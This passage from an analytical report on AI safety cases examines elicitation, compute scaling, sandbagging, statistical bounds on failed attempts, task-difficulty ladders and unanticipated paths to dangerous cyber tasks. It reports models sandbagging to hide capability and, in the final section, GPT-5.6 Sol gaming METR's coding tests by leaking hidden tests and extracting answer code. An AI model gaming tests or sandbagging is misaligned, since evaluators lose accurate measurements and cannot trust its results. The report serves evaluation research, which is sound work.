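In February 2025, Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, to try to find out how confident a reader should be in the same argument. Under this method, a developer first builds a logically sound case and then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. Until the developer has refuted a defeater or accepted it as a minor remaining doubt, the claim in doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it.

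Developers are badly placed to find these defeaters because they want the case to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team that wrote the case, by colleagues outside the team and by people outside the organization. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case.

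To estimate how likely each defeater in the template was to hold, Barrett, Fox and colleagues needed a panel of experts. They had no access to human ones, so they ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each copy a role, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results:

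| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers have training data that evaluators lack | 73% |
| New kinds of attack do harm faster than monitoring can catch them | 71% |
| Serious attack methods remain undisclosed | 69% |
| Total scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to withdraw a model | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the choice of tasks | 66% |
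| Evaluators cannot see all improvements made to models | 62% |
| A scheming model hides its ability during fine-tuning | 19% |

If the two defeaters against the proxy tasks (biased choice and misleading totals) were independent, these estimates would imply only about an 11% chance that neither holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters with further work, so the figures describe an unfinished template. They are also weak evidence about the defeaters. The estimates varied little from run to run, but 50 copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers had first tried the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, where it was better calibrated than human forecasters. Whether evaluators will bias a choice of tasks is a different sort of question, with no set date on which the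 answer will be known.

Combining estimates into one figure caused further trouble. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did this only for the seven-component fragment described earlier, which concerns how fast a developer could take a model offline after a new kind of attack. It does not include the proxy tasks. For illustration, they gave the seven components probabilities between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent, gave about 17%:

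0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The more cautious method adds up the doubts about the seven claims and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. Since a probability cannot be negative, the method guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least zero. So seven claims that each look fairly plausible can leave the reader with almost no confidence in the conclusion.

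Credible numbers were hard to obtain for several reasons. Many components call for a judgement about the future, such as whether executives would really withdraw a profitable model, and there is little data to base it on. The components also affect one another, because the same staff and budget may support several of them. Each added claim also brings some doubt, so a developer who states more assumptions ends up with a lower figure than one who leaves them unstated. Practitioners in other industries are sceptical too. In an earlier interview study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety specialists viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

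Barrett, Fox and colleagues conclude that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. In their illustration, refuting the doubt about slow detection raises confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown procedure raises it only to 20%. A developer could therefore reasonably begin with detection. The researchers also point out that some claims need no estimate. Once evaluators have checked the result, they can treat it as certain that the model did not beat the apprentice's score in that test, though the steps from that score to the conclusion remain uncertain.

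### Weak elicitation

The first of those steps is from "the model failed" to "the model cannot do the exercise". It fails when elicitation is weak, as in the 2024 case where new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one category of flaws from 5% to 71%. Repeating the original test would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but it would not have shown that the model could do better.

In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist to make its own teams' elicitation more systematic. Researchers first run a pilot study, then compare each technique with a baseline and report the techniques that did not help as well as those that did. The techniques include giving the model a command line, choosing the best of several answers and letting several copies criticise one another's work. According to AISI, research has found that such methods can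 improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. A developer whose model narrowly fails a test therefore has to consider that users might get it to pass with these methods, without training a new model.

#### More computation during the test

Letting a model work for longer is one of the simplest ways to improve its score. Evaluators usually limit each attempt to a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI and the security company Irregular studied the effect of raising these limits in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released in November 2025 gained more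 than older ones. As an illustration, AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold. AISI also cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, attempts cost AISI around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The analyst in the infrastructure example has $1,000, enough for about 100 attempts at the average price.

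An attacker would not need much skill to use a larger token budget. In a separate study of two simulated networks, AISI researchers found that models improved by up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the operator needed no special technical knowledge. This is a problem for the safety case template, which allows evaluators to put less effort into elicitation when the attacker is less skilled. That rule is reasonable for specialised training or elaborate scaffolding, but a beginner can buy more computation as easily as an expert can.

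In a June 2026 AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues examined the effect across several fields. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. When a run grew long, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary so that it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest as the usual budget.

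| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine; gain in the test's own points) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

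A failure at the usual token budget is better evidence of inability on some tests than on others. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. The institute reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

For the infrastructure example, the cyber results matter most. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. They counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of its budget, its score rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At the limit, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag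 exercises, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently at the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high score.

In the cyber tests, the models learned when they had succeeded. Attackers often get the same information, because they can see whether an exploit opened the system. This feedback can make a large difference to scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25.2 points when they learned whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they did not get this feedback.

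A low token budget affects long tasks most. In its research summary *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A real attack on a water company could well take longer than any of the exercises, so a tight budget is most likely to produce a misleading failure on a task like this.

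AISI now wants to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. A developer could adopt the same rule and count a failure only once the score has stopped rising. Even then, a failure would show only the limit of one method. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general techniques, and they caution that a score may level off because of the test's design, such as a time limit or poor handling of long runs. Different scaffolding might raise the score again.

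### Sandbagging

More computation only helps evaluators if the model is trying to succeed. A sandbagging model can fail however much computation it gets, and better tools won't necessarily raise its score, so evaluators need separate evidence that the model is trying.

Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on supervised fine-tuning. If a model can do a task but still fails after evaluators train it on correct solutions, it must be resisting the training. They argue that a scheming model could do this only after a sudden, large jump in capability. Evaluators can look for such jumps by comparing performance across smaller and larger models in the same family. If performance changes smoothly with size, a hidden jump is less likely. This evidence is indirect, since a sandbagging model could also distort some of the scores behind the trend. Goemans and colleagues suggest also tracking the model's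 error on its general training data, which depends less on how it behaves in a particular exercise.

In 2024 they considered the leading models very unlikely to be capable of such deception, and thought it less relevant to a safety case that deals only with human misuse. The 19% that Barrett, Fox and colleagues obtained for this defeater also came from a small model of that period. Neither judgement is strong evidence about newer systems. AISI expected such deception to matter more as capabilities advance, and said that safety cases for highly capable systems would have to account for models that sandbag or try to subvert their safeguards.

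### Chance and repeated failure

A model can also fail by bad luck. Suppose it has a probability p of solving an exercise on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all of n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. After n failures, evaluators can ask how large p could be before such a result would be surprising. If they use the common 5% standard, they set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

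p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were higher, the model would fail n times in a row less than 5% of the time. The table gives the bound for several values of n. The last column shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts if the true rate were equal to the bound.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
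|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition. That was enough to compare budgets across many tasks, but five failures on a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

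Evaluators therefore need to make many more attempts than the attacker would. If they make the same number and all of them fail, the attacker could still have up to a 95% chance of at least one success, as the row for 50 attempts shows. They would need 2,844 failures in a row to show, with the same 95% confidence, that the analyst's 100 attempts would have at most a 10% chance of producing a success. That is about 28 times as many attempts as the analyst can afford, and at $10 each they would cost about $28,000 for one exercise. A developer of advanced models can pay that, but it would have to pay it again for every exercise it tested this way.

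Pooling results across exercises requires fewer attempts but proves less. If a model fails all 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises five times each, the evaluators have 355 failures and can put the average success rate below about 0.8%. But the model could still succeed 45% of the time on one exercise and never on the others, and that exercise could test the one kind of flaw an attacker needs.

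The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a tool is missing, the token limit is too low for the exercise, or the model is sandbagging, every attempt will fail for the same reason. Repeating the test reduces the role of bad luck but doesn't remove these other causes, so evaluators need to deal with them before counting failed attempts.

Moreover, the bound applies only to success at the proxy. After 2,844 failures, and with good evidence on elicitation and sandbagging, the developer could say that the analyst would be unlikely to get a solution to that exercise from the model for $1,000. But the analyst may not need that skill to break into a real water company, and the failed attempts do not change the chance of this, called b in the earlier calculation.

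## Whether failing an easy task means failing a hard one

Many proxies are easier versions of the dangerous task, which is one of the four grounds for necessity described earlier. Evaluators who rely on this ground assume that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that fails one task also fails every harder one.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call a set of test items a Guttman scale if anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. School arithmetic comes close to this. Pupils who can do long division can nearly always add and multiply, so a pupil who fails at addition will probably fail at long division. It is much less clear that AI systems learn in this order.

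### A perfect ladder and one violation

The table shows invented results for six systems on four tasks, with the easiest on the left. In practice nobody could fill in the last column.

| | Locate a flaw from a description | Find a flaw nobody has described | Break into a simulated network | Attack a real water company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| System 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
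| System 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| System 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| System 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| System 6 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Among Systems 1 to 5, any system that can do a harder task can also do every easier one. If one of these systems fails the second task, finding an undescribed flaw, it also cannot attack the company. System 6 is an exception. It is one of three systems out of the six that fail the second task, but it can carry out the attack.

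This ladder still meets the usual statistical standard. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of entries that break the pattern. Here it is 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96, and researchers commonly accept 0.90 or higher. But the one exception is among the only two dangerous systems, so a developer who relied on the second task would miss one of the two.

The violation affects only one task. Both dangerous systems pass the first and third tasks, so within this group, failing either one still rules out the attack. Evaluators could also tell that something is wrong, because System 6 fails one safe task and passes a harder one. They would have no such sign if a system failed in the simulated network but would succeed against the real company.

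### Models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones

The best-known study of this pattern is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 was the most advanced model in it. The study tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of problem: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and small text-editing jobs. For most kinds, it used a feature that tracks how hard people find a problem, such as the number of carries in an addition. With the help of human participants, it then expressed difficulty as the percentage of average people expected to fail, from 0 to 100. It also presented the problems in 15 wordings.

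All the models became less accurate as problems got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where they would fail. But the models also failed at very simple problems. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard problems. GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy problems only in science.

For an inability argument, these results are weaker evidence against the ladder than they seem. The researchers measured how often ordinary answers were right, and some errors depended on the wording of the prompt. They describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when a user writes "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed when the user writes "3913 + 92 =". An evaluator who tried both wordings would conclude that the model can add small numbers. This unreliability is a serious problem for users, but careful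 elicitation would remove some of it.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of the same pattern in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples were anecdotal, so they don't show how common the pattern was. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, measured its frequency with pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, at 92.2%, meaning it missed the easier question about 8% of the time when it solved the harder one. The causes included irrelevant information and misread questions. More capable models were usually more consistent.

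Later studies found more gaps between what is easy for people and what is easy for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in puzzles with rules about letters, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy and the models clearly knew them. *RIDE* (2025) finds mismatches between human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions and the error rates of 35 models.

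A model can even switch to a better method when a problem is harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small reasoning model correctly answered 4.5% of easy problems in Swahili but 35.7% of medium ones. It had almost entirely stopped reasoning in Swahili on the medium problems, and it probably did better because it was using a language it knew well. An evaluator who gave it only the easy problems would have badly underestimated how well it could do on the medium ones.

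### Claude Opus 4.6 on software and on unfamiliar games

A more recent example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. But it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games.

In the *ARC-AGI-3* games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Most of the games take people only a few minutes. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. People can solve all of the games in this sense, but any one person might not solve them all.

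The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the Foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took ten gets 1%. Slowness alone cannot explain Opus 4.6's very low score, however. The Foundation stopped each attempt at a level after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that completed every level just within the limit would score roughly 4%. Opus 4.6 scored an eighth of that, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

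Most people would rank a game of a few minutes as far easier than 12 hours of programming. An evaluator who used the games as an easier proxy for long software tasks would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not do those tasks. This example shows how badly a proxy can fail when the tasks have little in common. It does not show how often proxies fail, because no developer has proposed this one and the Foundation deliberately looked for tasks that people find easy and models find hard.

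Weak elicitation explains part of the gap. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when it was given scaffolding that researchers had developed on three other games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the scaffolding. The Foundation's explanation is that current models reason well in fields where they have enough knowledge and their training gave exact feedback on correct answers, as in programming. If so, the order of tasks by difficulty depends on how developers trained the model and may differ between models.

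Such gaps can also close quickly. In September 2026, the Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard setup, the best comparable result by then. But a later model closing the gap does not strengthen a safety case for Opus 4.6.

### The evidence for a general ability

Scores on different tests are closely related, so gaps of this size are not typical. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

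This agreement led Epoch to summarise many benchmarks in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch also fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score of a model with a given index value. A model whose ability is well above a benchmark's difficulty will probably do well on it, and one far below will probably do badly.

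*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden abilities behind many scores, to a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared.

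Zhu also tested whether models' scores on some benchmarks predict their scores on another. He held out each of four benchmarks of paid professional work or work with tools, and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained most of the variation between models (77%), and a set of three factors explained 81%.

Researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. The table compares Zhu's result with his summaries of earlier results by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Maimon and colleagues (2026).

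| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor; mean correlation 0.73 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor |

As Zhu points out, the number of factors depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide which ones to keep. Finding one factor is therefore weak evidence that only one ability exists.

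Progress over time also inflates the agreement between tests, because it is a common cause of the kind described earlier. A sample covering many years will show high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In Zhu's data, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% once he removed the effect of release date, though the uncertainty range included no drop. In the study by Kearns on which Zhu based his own, adjusting for model size instead lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Evaluators mostly need to compare new models with one another, and the correlations among these are probably weaker than the headline figures.

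#### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

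Inferring that a model will fail a hard task because it fails an easy one is much safer if there is a deep reason that abilities rise together. If the pattern is contingent on developers' choices, a developer could concentrate on one field and leave easier tasks in other fields behind. Epoch found a slight sign of this. A general component captured about half the variance in its data, and a second, barely significant component separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were relatively good at carrying out long tasks with tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The Epoch analysis treats this as slight evidence for the contingent view, and finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialised training data.

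### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A forecast can also be based on a task's demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or volume of work. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings alone which questions each of 15 language models would get right.

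The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly had a higher forecast probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The average was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. On new benchmarks, the forecasts lost more accuracy for reasoning models than for others. The collection also had few very hard questions and few tasks in which a model has to act over many steps, so the results are little evidence about tasks such as attacking a water company.

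The scales are still useful for stating exactly when one task is easier than another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its second ability. Yet it would have a reasonable chance at a task with demands of 1, 2, 4 and 2. These demands add up to 9, against 5 for the task it fails, so most people would probably call this task harder.

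Failing a proxy therefore implies failing the dangerous task only if the proxy demands no more than the dangerous task on every scale, not just in total. Safe tests can easily break this condition because they are artificial. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is, and a toy network built for a test may be less like the model's training material than a real company's network. Failing on the toy network would then not imply failing on the real one, even if the toy network were simpler in every other way.

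### A forecast and a necessary condition

Correlations this strong are good enough for forecasts, which can help a developer decide which models need closer testing, but premise 1 has to hold for every system that could do the dangerous task.

Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If scores on two benchmarks with that correlation followed a normal distribution, about 23% of the models in the lower half on one would be in the upper half on the other. A developer who assumed that models in the lower half on the first benchmark were incapable of the second would be wrong about those models. For benchmarks in the same category, where the correlation was 0.79, the share of such models would still be about 20%.

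Averages are also least reliable for unusual systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes Epoch's warning that narrow models may get low scores on its index "despite being very capable within their domain." A model trained mainly on biological data or software exploits could fail many easy general tests and still be dangerous in its own field. The samples used to calculate the correlations include very few such models.

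The results on closely matched tasks are more encouraging. If the 8% that Yang and colleagues found for GPT-4 also applied across systems, 8% of those able to do the dangerous task would fail an easier version. In the earlier example, where 10% of systems were dangerous and 80% of harmless ones failed, a failure would then reduce the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 1.1%. The 8% figure comes from pairs of exam-style questions given to one model, so it is at best a hint of what evaluators could achieve with good matching.

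### When the ladder is more credible

Failing a proxy is better evidence that a model would fail the dangerous task when the two tasks are similar, because there are fewer abilities on which the proxy could demand more than the dangerous task does. *RELIC* (2025) supports this for one narrow task, deciding whether strings of words fit an invented grammar. The same grammars and strings were hard for most models. GPT-4.1 mini and nano differed, probably because they tended to answer yes whatever the string.

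The best way to make a similar but easier task is to remove parts of the dangerous one. An evaluator might keep the same kind of network, tools and instructions, but remove the defenders or shorten the attack. Each removal should make the task easier for any system, unless it takes away outside help, as mentioned earlier. If the evaluator instead replaces the network with a puzzle that people find simpler, the new task may not be easier for every system. The format matters too, since the Swahili example suggests that a model may use a worse method on an easy test than on a hard one.

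Evaluators should be careful with tests that unlock each task only after the previous one is passed. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to complete each level to reach the next, so nobody can fail level 2 and pass level 5. The results look like a perfect Guttman scale, but a model stuck at level 2 might have passed level 5 if someone had placed it there. A simulated attack has the same problem if each step must be completed before the next. A model that stops at step 5 is never tested on step 20, but in a real attack a human could do step 5 for it.

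Evaluators can check part of a ladder by looking for systems that pass a harder safe task but fail an easier one. Finding none is only moderately reassuring. If 30 models pass the harder task and all of them pass the easier one, the formula used earlier for repeated failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the share of such models that would fail the easier task. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 models with no exceptions. Far fewer models than that can do the hardest tests, and models from the same developer share so much training that they hardly count as independent cases.

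## Unanticipated paths to the dangerous task

System 6 in the invented ladder could attack the water company even though it could not find an undescribed flaw. It must have used an alternative path, which is a way to do the dangerous task without the skill the proxy measures. Whether a path is alternative depends on the proxy. Tricking an employee into giving up a password is an alternative path if the proxy is a set of flaw-finding exercises, but not if it is a test of persuasion.

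Evaluators can add a test for any path they know about. Barnett and Thiergart worry about the paths nobody anticipated when choosing the proxy.

Overlooking a threat is different from missing an alternative path to a harm the evaluators had in mind. If they consider only whether a model could help someone shut down the water company's pumps, their results won't show whether it could help steal customers' bank details. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Evaluators have written separate tests for some of these, as ARC did for replication, but anyone who relied on the benchmarks alone would have no evidence about them.

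Weak elicitation is a failure to test the expected path properly. Evaluators can distinguish it from an alternative path by asking whether the model would pass if they could bring out everything it can do on the proxy. If it would pass, the problem was weak elicitation. If it would still fail but could do the dangerous task, there is an alternative path.

An unanticipated path to the dangerous task is easy to confuse with weak elicitation when a model has an unexpected way of doing the proxy itself. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model may fail to learn a task from the evaluators' demonstrations but still be able to do it with a strategy the evaluators did not think of. Such a model could have passed the proxy, so its failure counts as weak elicitation.

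### Kinds of alternative path

Alternative paths avoid the tested skill in different ways. The table gives a harmless example of each kind of path, with a test that a person could fail and still be able to do the task.

| Kind of path | Harmless example | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|
| Another method | A shopkeeper who always loses count weighs a jar of identical coins and divides by the weight of one | Counting coins by hand |
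| A missing skill supplied by people or tools | A tourist who cannot read Japanese orders dinner with a translation app | Reading a menu unaided |
| Several modest abilities combined | Someone who can answer only a third of a crossword's clues finishes it, because each answer supplies letters for others | Answering the clues one at a time, without the grid |
| A skill learned during the attempt | A beginner with a sewing machine has to shorten six pairs of curtains and sews well by the third | Sewing one straight seam on the first day |
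| A flaw in the setting that removes the hard step | A visitor lost in a hedge maze leaves through a gap in the hedge | Finding the way through an intact maze |

If tools might make up for a skill the model lacks, evaluators can provide those tools during the test. Help from people, such as the TaskRabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4, is harder to reproduce.

Combined abilities make thresholds hard to set. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about his work with a team at Anthropic, described an attempt to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering. The team could not defend the combinations it came up with. A model slightly below all three levels would count as safe, although nobody had shown that it could not use its other skills to make up for a weakness in one.

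Any test that takes place at a single moment can miss capabilities that a system would learn while attempting the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system able to acquire new capabilities by itself should no longer be thought of as having a fixed set of them. Evaluators can allow for some learning by making the test as long as the real task and providing the same reference material, but these changes make the test much more expensive.

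Whether the setting has a flaw depends more on the target than on the model. If a water company has left the factory password on its pump controls, even a weak model could help someone log in. Tests on a well-secured imitation would not reveal this, however carefully evaluators ran them.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second (25 kHz) without capacitors.

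He put ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, which could connect them in many different ways. A computer tried out various switch settings, measured how each physical circuit behaved, and combined and altered the settings of the best circuits to produce new ones. Nobody specified how the circuit should work, only what score it would get. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

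score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and exactly on target. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell added this reward to give the search a starting point, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate.

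Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

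The assumed prerequisite for a high score was that a circuit generate its own oscillation. The radio circuits scored well without doing this because the laboratory supplied a signal from outside. If an engineer had tested them in a room shielded from radio waves, as a proxy for how they would score in the laboratory, the circuits would presumably have failed. The engineer would then have wrongly concluded that they could not get a high score in the laboratory.

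These circuits scored highly in another way, but they did not do what Layzell wanted. The ten real oscillators are a closer parallel to a misleading safety test, because they did the intended task but failed to oscillate in simulation, which here corresponds to the safe test. The simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical circuit. Bird and Layzell suspected that the programmable switches played an important part, but they could not measure inside them.

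In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to zero volts. Once a simulation included the oscilloscope as a resistance, the simulated circuit worked too. Evaluators can likewise correct a test environment after they learn what it lacks. Bird and Layzell argue that programmers have to specify a simulation's possible interactions in advance, so it cannot contain an influence that nobody thought of.

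The experiment is only a limited guide to dangerous tasks. The search could test many circuits on real hardware and got an exact score each time, whereas someone attacking a water company gets far less feedback and may be caught after a few attempts. The evolved circuits were also fragile. Some stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected, and swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by 30%. The experiment shows that a path the designers did not foresee can work, but not how often an AI system would find one.

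### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of shortcuts

On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model often got its results by cheating.

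METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task does not allow, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how these attempts count:

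| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite.

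The designers meant to test whether the model could write the software. In the cheating attempts, the model could satisfy the automatic scorer without showing that ability, because a flaw in the setting removed the hard step. Marking such an attempt as a failure is defensible if the question is how well the model programs. But the failure does not show that the model could not have written the software, because it may have cheated only because that was easier.

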